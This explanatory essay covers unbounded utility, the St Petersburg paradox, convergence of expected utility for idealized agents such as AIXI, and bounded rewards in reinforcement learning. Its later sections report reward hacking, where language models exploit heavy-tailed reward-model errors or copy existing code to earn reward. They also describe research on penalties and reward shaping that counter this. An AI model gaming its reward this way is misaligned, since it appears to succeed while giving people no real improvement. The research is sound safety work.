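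Lists can have any number of entries, even infinitely many, but one entry must always be the most important. An agent may care about today's happiness infinitely more than tomorrow's, tomorrow's infinitely more than the next day's, and so on forever, but it may not care about each day's happiness infinitely more than the previous day's. Suppose each outcome in an endless series were infinitely better than the last. A gamble with a positive chance of every outcome would be better than any of them, because its chance of the next outcome in the series would outweigh getting any given outcome for certain. The gamble's exact probabilities would make no difference. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising and don't claim that it is intuitive.

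Every entry has to be bounded, including those that only break ties. Suppose each outcome has a list of the form (x, 1/x), with x greater than 0 and no more than 1. The first entry is bounded, and no sequence of outcomes keeps doubling. But we can combine outcomes so that their first entries always average ½:

| Gamble | Value |
|---|---|
| 2/3 chance of (1/4, 4), 1/3 chance of (1, 1) | (½, 3) |
| 4/7 chance of (1/8, 8), 3/7 chance of (1, 1) | (½, 5) |
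| 8/15 chance of (1/16, 16), 7/15 chance of (1, 1) | (½, 9) |

These gambles are better than the outcome (½, 2) by 1, 3, 7 and so on without end in the second entry, so the St Petersburg problem arises again if the tie-breaker is unbounded.

Whether these lists are a real alternative to bounded utility depends on whether preferences must satisfy Continuity, which Maggie's violate. Russell (2020) notes in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that, given Continuity, Countable Independence is equivalent to having an ordinary bounded utility function. He calls the demand for such a function "an overreaction" if Continuity is not assumed.

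Bales pointed out that Continuity is the one axiom without a money pump. An agent might satisfy Countable Independence to avoid a sure loss, but it doesn't need to satisfy Continuity to avoid one, so the coherence argument doesn't show that it must have an ordinary bounded utility function.

If almost every choice slightly changes the chance of the most important outcome, an agent using the lists will almost never reach the second entry. The lists also don't help Methuselah. No number of extra years is infinitely better for him than a dollar, so his preferences still violate Limitedness.

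### Other ways out

In his first post, *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano says that the easiest way out is to deny that utility is unbounded. But he adds that this is a claim about what we want, so it isn't clear that we can simply reject unbounded utility. People who think they have unbounded preferences may prefer to give up something else. (Objections to having any ceiling at all come up later, as does the proposal to limit which gambles an agent may believe in.)

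One alternative to bounding utility is to treat all infinitely good gambles as tied, as the critic's new axioms do, or as incomparable. Christiano calls this response common but unsatisfying. An agent whose prospects are already infinitely good would not care about getting an extra dollar in every outcome, or about doubling the probability of every good outcome.

The problem can also spread to ordinary decisions. Suppose the walker with the umbrella thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the day will end with a St Petersburg game. Taking the umbrella and leaving it then both have infinite expected utility, so expected utility no longer gives the walker a reason to prefer either. Wakker mentions a method from the economics of growth that could help. It averages the difference between two options instead of comparing their averages. The game adds the same amount whether or not the walker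 takes the umbrella, so it cancels out. But this method doesn't rank Lin's tickets, because the difference between two independent St Petersburg prizes has no expected value.

Utility could also be bounded above but not below, or the other way round. This avoids Christiano's proof that uses alternating good and bad outcomes. Christiano doesn't find the asymmetry appealing, and an agent with such preferences still can't compare all the gambles on its unbounded side without violating Dominance.

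Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. Suppose an agent treats any chance below one in a thousand as zero. It prefers a 1 in 600 chance of a million dollars to one dollar for certain. Now suppose a coin flip cancels the prize on tails, whichever option the agent has chosen. The chance of the million falls to 1 in 1,200, so the agent ignores it and prefers the 1 in 2 chance of a dollar. Its preference has reversed although both options changed in the same way, which violates Independence. The violation involves only a few outcomes, and Christiano considers that much worse than having bounded utility. Ignoring small probabilities is also a timid theory in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, and they argue that timid theories tend to require extreme risk aversion.

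#### Stochastic dominance

A less drastic option is to give up expected utility as a general rule and keep stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, T stochastically dominates S because it has a higher chance of yielding at least 4 and the same chance of reaching each higher prize.

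*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes stochastic dominance as a general theory of rational choice. The theory never requires anyone to give up a fortune for a St Petersburg ticket, because the ticket has a high chance of paying very little. It also allows Lin to avoid her loss. At home, B plus $50 stochastically dominates A, so she has a reason to go. At the door, neither A nor $116 dominates the other, so she may swap, but she may also keep A and end up $50 worse off.

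Stochastic dominance seems too weak for ordinary decisions. If one option is worth 1 for certain and another is an even chance of 3 or nothing, neither dominates the other, although the second has a higher expected value. Tarsney answers that we are usually very uncertain about how good the rest of the world is, and that this uncertainty can make one option dominate another when it otherwise would not.

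For example, suppose the rest of the world adds some unknown whole number, which may be negative. Zero is the most likely, and each step further from zero is 10% less likely than the one before. The chance that the total reaches a given level is then:

| Total of at least | −10 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 1, no uncertainty | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Even chance of 3, no uncertainty | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
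| Certain 1, with uncertainty | 85.1% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 20.4% |
| Even chance of 3, with uncertainty | 85.7% | 54.5% | 50.0% | 21.8% |

With the added uncertainty, the gamble has a higher chance than the certain 1 of bringing the total to at least any given level, including those not in the table, so it stochastically dominates the certain 1. But the agent may still refuse some long shots with positive expected value. For example, although giving up 1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of ten billion has an expected gain of 9, it lowers the chance that the total is at least zero from about 53% to about 47%.

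Dominance leaves many pairs of options unranked, which is a drawback of Tarsney's answer. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it absurd to say that neither option is more rational whenever neither dominates the other, and recommends using dominance only when expected values fail. Another drawback is that what an agent should do depends on how uncertain it is about things its choice can't affect. Two agents facing the same offer could have different obligations because one knows more about distant galaxies.

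Goodsell's *Decision theory unbound* starts similarly. It treats the puzzles about unbounded utility as a reason to examine the most basic principles connecting probability and value, and leaves expected utility theory as a further question.

#### Giving up preferences over probabilities

Christiano's own suggestion for someone committed to unbounded utility is more radical. He thinks they should stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty and stop trying to have preferences between gambles. He points out that the choices we face are always between uncertain situations rather than abstract gambles, and that we could have preferences about those situations directly.

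One way to do this would be to describe an uncertain situation as a sequence of finite gambles that approximate it increasingly closely. In Christiano's gamble, with utilities 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, the expected utility alternates between ½ and 0 as we add terms. An agent could value the situation at ½ if every approximation stops after an odd number of terms, and at 0 if every one stops after an even number. This would avoid the contradiction because the agent's preferences would depend on the sequence of approximations as well as on outcomes and their probabilities.

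When a reader proposed this, Christiano asked what in an agent's state of mind would determine which series to use, and whether there are any sensible preferences over these series. He has no finished theory of his own, so the drawbacks of this option are hard to judge. The theorems that connect preferences with expected utility would not apply to an agent that took this option, since they all start from preferences between options or gambles.

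The options compare as follows:

| Way out | Is T better than S? | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Yes | Enough extra lives or years eventually add almost nothing |
| Ranked lists of bounded utilities | Yes | The smallest chance of a higher value outweighs any lower one |
| Infinitely good gambles are tied | No, they are tied | Ordinary choices may become ties too |
| Infinitely good gambles are unranked | No preference | Dominance fails for these gambles |
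| Ignoring tiny probabilities | Yes | Independence fails even for finite gambles |
| Stochastic dominance only | Yes | Many ordinary choices may be unranked |
| No preferences over probabilities | Depends on how we describe them | Nobody has worked out the replacement |

### Whether paradoxical cases should count

A reader of Christiano's second post questioned whether any of this counts against unbounded utility, since the St Petersburg game is known to produce strange results under many theories. Theories about how to value populations of different sizes all have strange consequences too, and we don't reject one of them just for that.

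The reader thought that principles developed for finite cases may need adjusting for infinite ones, and suggested limiting the Sure Thing Principle so that it doesn't apply to gambles worth more than any of their possible outcomes.

The proposed restriction would exclude the St Petersburg game, but it doesn't exclude Christiano's gamble with alternating good and bad outcomes, because some outcomes are better than the gamble and others are worse, however the agent values it. The contradiction therefore remains. A restriction that covered both cases would have to exclude a much larger class of gambles.

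Christiano replied that his result is an inconsistency, not just a strange consequence. If we keep transitivity, and outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, then a mixture of gambles that are all better than X can fail to be even as good as X. He doesn't think a procedure with this property should be called expected utility maximization, even if it assigns options numbers labeled "utilities". He concludes that no preferences over all gambles maximize an unbounded utility function, and that we can't repair the idea without giving up one of its defining features.

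He also thought the difficult cases matter in practice. On a conventional utilitarian view, they seem overwhelmingly important even before we consider exotic possibilities.

Whether a theory without these principles still counts as expected utility depends partly on how the term is defined. Tarsney proposes his theory as a replacement for expected utility. But the definition matters for the coherence argument, whose conclusion is that capable agents will choose as if they were maximizing expected utility. If Christiano is right, an agent with unbounded preferences can't fit that description over all gambles, however capable it is.

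He said that he might be wrong about which features are essential to expected utility, and in a later addition to his first post he was more sympathetic to giving up Dominance and Weak Dominance. He also accepted that maximizing an unbounded utility function might describe an agent well in a more limited range of situations. But he noted that if the agent only considers gambles over a fixed, finite list of outcomes, its utility function is bounded anyway, because one of the outcomes must be the best.

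## What an AI would have to believe for its expected utilities to converge

The ways out described so far change how an agent ranks gambles. An agent could instead keep its unbounded utility function and have beliefs under which none of its options is a St Petersburg game. If it considers huge stakes improbable enough, its expected utilities converge to finite numbers, and it can compare its options in the usual way.

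### Making huge stakes improbable

Suppose the St Petersburg game paid 1.5ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ for heads on flip n. The possible results then add the following amounts to the expected utility:

| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize 1.5ⁿ | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Prize 2ⁿ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Infinite |

As in the earlier game with prizes of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the probabilities shrink faster than the prizes grow. The game is worth 3, even though the prize for heads on the fortieth flip is about 11 million.

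Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher who does not favor unbounded utility himself, made this point in reply to Christiano's first post. He suggested that the gambles an agent can believe in might be closed under finite mixing but not under infinite mixing. The set of gambles with finite expected utility is an example. A coin flip between a gamble worth 3 and one worth 2 is worth 2.5, so it belongs to the set, as does any other mixture of finitely many members. An infinite mixture may not, since the St Petersburg game is an infinite mixture of sure things and its expected utility is infinite.

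The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only involve mixtures of finitely many gambles at a time, so an agent with unbounded utility can satisfy them over the set of gambles with finite expected utility. It can also satisfy Dominance over this set, because a mixture with a finite expected utility is worth the average of its parts. Christiano's proof doesn't apply, because it uses a gamble G that is not in the set.

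Evidence can't move the agent out of the set either. Suppose utilities are never negative and the agent's expected utility is 3. If it then learns something it had given a 1% chance, its expected utility can rise to at most 300, because a 1% chance of anything higher would have made the original expected utility more than 3. The agent can therefore never come to believe that it holds a ticket like Lin's.

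Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, also objected to the assumption that beliefs can be mixed infinitely. He suggested that, as n grows, a game lasting up to n rounds might become improbable faster than it becomes hard to describe.

Christiano agreed that his proofs assume preferences over all gambles, and that one could reasonably reject that assumption. But he thought preferences over impossible gambles could still reveal a problem. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, learning that B can never happen doesn't make those preferences more sensible. Soares largely accepted this, and said that a defender of unbounded utility would eventually have to explain what is wrong with the idea of a St Petersburg game.

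### The universal prior

An agent's beliefs depend on its prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. The best-known prior for an idealized AI is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to simpler ones. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is K bits long, the hypothesis gets a weight of 1/2ᴷ, so one whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets a weight of about one in a million.

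AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, uses this prior. It applies the prior to rewards as well as to the environment, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). No program can compute the prior's weights exactly, so nobody can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a model of an agent with unlimited computing power.

The universal prior makes complicated hypotheses improbable, but a simple hypothesis can involve enormous stakes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, shows this with the stranger from Pascal's mugging. If the stranger promises to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, we can reply that the full story would take more than 332 bits to write down. Its weight would then be less than 1/2³³², or about one in a googol, which cancels out the promised lives. But the stranger could just as easily promise to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol). To cancel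 that out, the story would have to be more than a googol bits long. It can be far shorter, because "10 to the power of a googol" is a short phrase.

Long hypotheses with tiny weights hardly affect a forecast, because no hypothesis can make an event more than 100% likely. If utility has no upper bound, however, one such hypothesis can still dominate an expected utility.

Garrabrant described a program that flips a coin until it lands heads, say on flip n, then searches the possible outcomes for one with a utility of at least 2ⁿ and produces it. The search always succeeds if utility is unbounded and computable. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the universal prior gives at least a 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance that the world works this way. Even that small chance of a St Petersburg game has infinite expected utility, and the agent has that chance whatever it does.

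### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc had already proved a general result of this kind. In the model used by de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, the environment is an unknown function. The agent chooses a number as its input, receives a number as the output, and assigns a utility to the output. It has tried finitely many inputs so far. The theorem has three conditions:

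- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- These probabilities have a computable floor. Given the code for any of these functions, some program can return a positive number that is no higher than the function's probability.
- Utility is unbounded, and its size never falls below that of some unbounded computable function. Any unbounded utility function that a program can calculate meets this condition.

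The conclusion is that the expected utility of every untried input fails to converge. The proof has four steps:

1. List all computer programs in order. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the untried input, ignoring programs that never finish.
2. No computable function stays above B. If one did, we could write a program that looks up its own position in the list and outputs the function's value for that position. But B counts this program's output, so B would be at least as large as the function there.
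3. Turn each program that finishes into a hypothesis about the environment. For the inputs already tried, the hypothesis gives the known results. For any other input, it gives the first output whose utility is at least as large as the program's own output. The hypothesis fits the data and is computable, so the agent must give it a positive probability.
4. The floor under these probabilities shrinks at a computable rate, such as 1/2ⁿ. The largest utilities grow as fast as B, which exceeds 2ⁿ infinitely often. So infinitely many hypotheses each add at least 1 to the expected utility, or subtract at least 1 from it.

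Making utility grow more slowly, for example as the logarithm of the output, doesn't make expected utility converge, because the third step then finds a larger output. Bounded utility always gives a finite expected utility, so de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and assign utility to everything they will ever perceive. If a computable utility function has no upper limit, every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between policies.

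De Blanc lists four ways to avoid divergence. Utility could depend on something other than perceptions, just as people care about their families and not only about seeing them. Convergence would then depend on the particular utility function. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses. Its utility could be bounded, which he thinks may be the simplest approach. Or its utility could be uncomputable.

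His example of an uncomputable utility is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's perceptions. A simple environment can't produce very complicated perceptions, so large utilities require complicated hypotheses. Expected utilities are then finite if the nth program has a probability proportional to 1/2ⁿ, as in de Blanc's sample prior. They aren't finite with AIXI's weights of 1/2ᴷ, which shrink so slowly that the average complexity of a hypothesis is infinite. An agent with this utility would also want its experiences to be as hard to describe as possible, which is an odd goal for an AI.

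### A counterexample that fails

A LessWrong contributor tried to refute de Blanc's theorem by making his own list of possible worlds and giving them probabilities that made the expected utility finite. The counterexample fails because the theorem requires the list to include every computable function that fits the observations.

One commenter showed that the list left out computable functions that fit the observations just as well. Changing a listed function's values for inputs that the agent hasn't tried produces such a function. The contributor accepted that his counterexample failed.

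The example shows that expected utilities can converge if the agent rules out some hypotheses that fit its evidence. The contributor suggested ruling out the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except 21 October 2011. But once an agent gives a hypothesis zero probability, no evidence can teach it that the hypothesis is true, even if ruling it out seemed harmless.

Another commenter warned against overselling the theorem because of its second condition. A program must be able to calculate a floor for each hypothesis's probability from the hypothesis's code, even though no program can always tell whether that code will ever produce an answer. Someone else proposed dividing each hypothesis's probability by its utility. This would make the sum converge, but it would break the second condition. To know how small the probability is, we would have to run the code to find the utility,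 and the code might run forever.

### Leverage penalties

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a similar rule in response to Pascal's mugging. If a hypothesis implies that you can affect a large number of people, its probability should fall in proportion to that number. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Hanson's reason is that only a few people can decide the fate of N others. If you could be anyone, the chance that you are one of those few is roughly 1/N.

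Suppose hypothesis n has a simplicity weight of 1/2ⁿ, and under it 2ⁿ lives depend on your choice. Each hypothesis adds 1 to the expected number of lives, so the total is infinite. A leverage penalty divides each weight by 2ⁿ, leaving 1/4ⁿ, and the rest of the probability goes to the hypothesis that nothing is at stake. Hypothesis n now adds 1/2ⁿ, so the total is 1.

The penalty also makes large stakes harder to believe in. One bit of evidence is an observation that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. To reach about even odds, the agent needs as many bits as the number of times its starting probability has been halved:

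| Lives at stake | Probability with penalty | Evidence without penalty | Evidence with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 1 in 1 million | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| 2²⁰, about 1 million | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 20 bits | 40 bits |
| 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ | 1 in 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 100 bits | 200 bits |

An agent can obtain enough evidence to overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky estimates that the penalty gives a starting probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ that the people of Earth will decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life. About 226 bits of evidence would raise that to about even odds, and our eyes send our brains roughly a million bits a second.

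Under the penalty, believing that a googolplex lives are at stake would require more than a googol bits of evidence. A century of sight, at a million bits a second, provides only about 3 × 10¹⁵. In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and the other person still can't believe that a googolplex lives are at stake. Later a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the telescope data and imply that humanity's descendants could number a googolplex. Anyone who applies the penalty must reject those equations too.

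The agent might still act sensibly. Suppose the stranger offers to save N lives, the penalty sets the probability that he is telling the truth at 1/N, and the sky is a billion times more likely to tear open if he is. Seeing it tear open raises the probability to about a billion divided by N, so the expected benefit is about a billion lives, however large N is. The agent hands over five dollars while remaining almost certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever. He would rather reconsider his prior if he saw the sky open, but he admits that this rule is underspecified.

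A leverage penalty alone doesn't make expected utility converge. If saving N lives has probability 1/N, saving N + 1 lives has probability 1/(N + 1), and so on, each possibility adds one expected life and the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the penalty with a simplicity weight. Each hypothesis then adds no more than its simplicity weight to the total, and those weights have a finite sum. He calls this his best idea for an AI's prior but considers the problem wide open.

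The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the stranger is lying or mistaken. It argues that, given results like Beckstead and Thomas's, this is the most promising way to explain why refusing him is rational. It concedes that an agent with such a prior might still take some long shots.

### The value of whole universes

Christiano objects that a leverage penalty fits claims about how much one person can affect, but not claims about how many people exist. Hanson argues that few people can have enormous influence over others, which gives no reason to doubt that an enormous number of people are leading ordinary lives. If a utility function counts every happy life in the universe, the stakes can be just as large without anyone having unusual influence.

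Christiano imagines a universe with 3↑↑↑3 people, a number equal to a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high. He thinks such a universe is only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than ours. For expected utilities to converge, the agent would have to consider it roughly 3↑↑↑3 times less likely. Christiano has heard people argue that we should be confident the world is gigantic, but never that we should be perfectly confident it isn't.

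He also argues that these possibilities affect practical decisions:

- There is at least a 5% chance that a future civilization could compute while using up almost no energy. It might then contain 10¹⁰⁰ times as many happy lives as we would otherwise expect.
- There is perhaps a 1% chance that resources gathered early would bring such a civilization exponential returns. This would make it larger still, which favours expanding into space as fast as possible.
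- There is perhaps a 20% chance that the universe is far larger than the part we can reach and contains many civilizations like ours. Avoiding extinction would then matter more than expanding quickly.

Each possibility we add increases the number of lives by a much larger factor than it reduces the probability, so the last one we add seems to determine the answer. Christiano says this is like rearranging the outcomes of a St Petersburg game until the comparison gives the result we want.

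Soares replied that people we can't affect shouldn't influence our decisions, and that computing errors would limit how long a civilization could last. He remained unsure and considered bounded utility a possible answer. His reply works best for an agent that cares only about the difference its choices make. If the AI's utility depends on the total number of happy lives anywhere, as in the example that led Christiano to write his posts, a penalty on the AI's influence doesn't make its expected utility finite.

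### AIXI's bounded rewards

AIXI uses the universal prior, but its expected utilities are finite because its rewards are bounded. At each step, AIXI acts and then receives a perception that includes a numerical reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) assumes that each reward lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, that there are finitely many possible actions and perceptions, and that the agent plans a finite number of steps ahead. AIXI's utility is the sum of its rewards, so with a maximum reward of 1 and a million steps, it never exceeds a million.

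Hutter made these assumptions to avoid proving that the expected values exist, and he notes that many of his theorems would hold under weaker ones. AIXI is therefore not evidence that a rational agent's utility has to be bounded. An agent that plans infinitely far ahead can discount later rewards, but its total is still bounded. For example, if no reward exceeds 1 and the weights on successive rewards are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total never exceeds 1.

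A later version of AIXI replaces the sum of rewards with a more general utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) require this function to be continuous, which means that two histories have almost the same utility if they are identical for long enough. They need continuity to prove that the agent has a best policy.

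If only finitely many things can happen at each step, as in their model, continuity implies that utility is bounded. Suppose utility were unbounded. At least one of the possible first steps would then have continuations of unbounded utility, and so would at least one of the second steps after it, and so on. Following these steps forever gives a single history with some finite utility. But however far we follow it, some other continuation has vastly higher utility, so the utility function isn't continuous.

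However, a bounded utility function need not have a best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can claim a reward only once, and claiming it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. This utility is always below 1, but waiting one more step always increases it, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

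## Whether trained agents ever face infinitely many outcomes

AIXI's utility is bounded because Hutter put a ceiling on its rewards. A trained agent gets its behaviour from machine learning, so it has no written utility function that we could check for a ceiling. Whether such an agent can end up in Lin's position depends on four separate questions:

- Is the training reward bounded?
- Is the goal that the agent ends up with bounded?
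- Does the agent's model of the world contain infinitely many outcomes?
- Can the world offer a gamble with infinitely many outcomes?

An agent's training reward, its goal, and the payoffs it can be offered may differ in whether they are bounded. For example, training on a bounded reward could produce an agent with an unbounded goal, which then operates in a world where nobody can offer it more than a few million dollars.

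### Bounds on the training reward

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward after each step, and the designer has to choose how to combine the rewards into one number. Van Roy (2025), in *Objectives*, a set of lecture notes, compares the usual methods. One is to discount later rewards by a factor γ, which is less than 1, so that the total is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If no reward is greater than r, the total is at most r × (1 + γ + γ² + …). If S is the sum in brackets, multiplying it by γ removes the first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). The total therefore never exceeds r/(1 − γ). With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 100, however long the agent runs.

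Discounting isn't enough to guarantee a finite total if the rewards can keep growing. If they grow by 2% a step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, each discounted reward is 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 times the last, and the total is infinite. One of Van Roy's examples is an investor whose reward is the amount of money it spends, which has no ceiling because its wealth can always grow. He recommends a reward that rises more slowly as spending increases, but such a function can still rise without limit, as Menger's point about the St Petersburg game showed.

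We can also think of γ as the chance that the agent continues after each step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 per step collects 100 on average, though there is no limit to how much it might collect. With γ = ½, this is the harmless coin game described earlier, which has prizes of 1, 2, 3 and so on and an expected utility of 2.

| How the rewards combine | Limit if no reward exceeds 1 |
|---|---|
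| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 100 |
| Sum over an episode of 500 steps | 500 |
| Average per step, forever | 1 |
| Plain sum, forever | None |

Many training tasks end after a limited number of steps, which bounds the total reward even without discounting. Someone selling concert tickets, for instance, can't earn more than the number of seats times the highest price. Van Roy also describes a language model that is rewarded only if it finishes with a verifiably correct solution to a maths problem. If a correct solution earns 1, the total is always 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of solving the problem.

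A plain sum of rewards over infinitely many steps is usually infinite or undefined. It is infinite both for an agent that earns 1 at every step and for one that earns 1 at every hundredth step. Their average rewards differ, at 1 and 0.01. But rewards earned at only finitely many steps don't affect the long-run average, so every game of Tetris that ends has an average of zero, whether the player cleared ten rows or ten thousand. Van Roy therefore breaks ties with a second score, which for finished games is the total number of rows cleared.

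The two scores form a ranked list like Maggie's, and the second has no upper limit. Russell and Isaacs found that the St Petersburg problem returns in this case. The problem doesn't arise in Tetris itself, because the board has finitely many configurations. If a fixed way of playing is sure to lose eventually, long games therefore become improbable fast enough for the expected number of rows to be finite.

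### Rewards with rare extreme values

Designers can't write a formula for a good answer to every question, so they often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model makes mistakes, so designers also penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 measure this distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original.

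Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty is enough. They treat each score as the answer's true value plus an error. The result depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the errors make the scores heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

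For example, suppose the original model has a 1/t² chance of giving an answer that scores above t, for any t of at least 1. Its average score is 2. Now suppose training raises the chance of a score above t to 10/t and changes nothing else about the relative probabilities of answers:

| Threshold t | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chance of scoring above t | 1 in a million | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
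| New chance | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| New average score | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| KL divergence | 0.08 | 0.00015 | 0.0000002 |

From one column to the next, the extreme scores become a thousand times larger and a thousand times less likely, much like the prizes in the St Petersburg game. The last model differs from the original in only one answer out of 100 million, so its answers are practically no better. Its average score is still eleven times higher, even though the original average is finite.

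If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the answers' true value, relaxing the penalty makes the true value rise without limit, assuming it has no ceiling. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of true value. Suppose true values follow a bell curve around 0, and the reward model makes large errors only about answers with values between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go to answers in that range with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true value back to 0. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that selection can be actively harmful. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, higher scores go with lower true value among the top scorers.

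Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models on 30,000 random strings of tokens (words and word fragments) and 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A model that used the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a KL divergence of about 13. They could search only a small part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the tests don't rule out a few extreme scores.

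In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues point out that a reward model with a limit on the length of its input has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, can't be heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters only whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

### Later work and bounded scores

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, whereas Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratios first and then takes the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios count for much more. The Rényi divergence is about 4.6 in all three columns of the table above, so making the extreme answers rarer does not reduce the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove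 that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how much the average score can rise. Their proof covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws like the one in the table.

Because commonly used open reward models look roughly light-tailed, Zhang and colleagues made the scores heavy-tailed. In one version, they raised the size of each score to the eighth power, so a score of 1 stayed the same and a score of 3 became 6,561. Under a KL penalty, the score used in training kept rising, but a stronger reward model's rating of the same answers rose and then collapsed. Under the Rényi penalties, that rating rose and then levelled off. In another experiment, they left the scores unaltered and trained a model to find strings of tokens that fooled a reward model. The KL version still produced heavier tails.

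Another way to improve the reward model is to retrain it on the bad behaviour it failed to catch. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that this didn't stop models from exploiting the reward, and that the reward model's accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%.

The more direct solution is to bound the scores, which Kwa and colleagues agree would prevent the failure they describe. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract a reference answer's score from each answer's score, then use an S-shaped function to map the difference to a value between 0 and 1. An answer 10 points better than the reference gets 0.99995, and another 10 points adds almost nothing.

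They compared several methods by training the same small language model with each, then asking another language model how often its answers beat those from before this training:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.1% |
| Clip scores to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0% |
| Rescale between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Squeeze into 0 to 1 with the S-shaped function | 70.8% |

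The clipping method's limits move with the average, so they don't set a fixed ceiling. A fixed ceiling doesn't always prevent exploitation either, since an S-shaped function that rose slowly at first and then abruptly still led to exploitation later in training. Fu and colleagues want bounded rewards because very large ones destabilize the part of training that predicts future reward, a reason unrelated to dominance or infinite gambles. If each step's reward is less than 1 in size and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the total lies between −100 and 100, so its variance is at most 10,000.

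Where designers put the bound also matters. Kwa and colleagues warn that if designers bound only the average score, the model in the last column of the first table can come close to the ceiling with almost no KL divergence from the original, and every near-optimal model is about as good as the original. Bounding each score separately avoids this but can remove information that the agent needs. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits has no reason to pay attention to huge gains or losses.

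### The goal that training leaves behind

An agent's goal may be unbounded even if its reward is bounded, because, as Levine noted, a trained agent often doesn't adopt the reward as its goal. *Kevin* (2025) gives a small example from training language models to write fast code for graphics processors. Early models often copied or called the existing code they were supposed to replace. The copies were probably the only answers that earned any reward, so training reinforced copying.

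Suppose a warehouse robot sorts at most one parcel per step and earns a reward of 1 for each. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, its total discounted reward never exceeds 100. But if the robot ends up caring about the number of parcels sorted, regardless of when, its utility is unbounded. Conversely, an agent trained on a game score with no upper limit might learn only to want to finish the current level.

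We can't always infer an agent's goal from its behaviour during training. Suppose three agents value x dollars at x, at x up to a ceiling of a million, and at x/(1 + x/10¹²), respectively. Only the first has unbounded utility, but if no training task involves more than a thousand dollars, the first two make exactly the same choices. The third agent's utilities differ from theirs by at most one part in a billion, so it also makes the same choices unless two options are almost tied.

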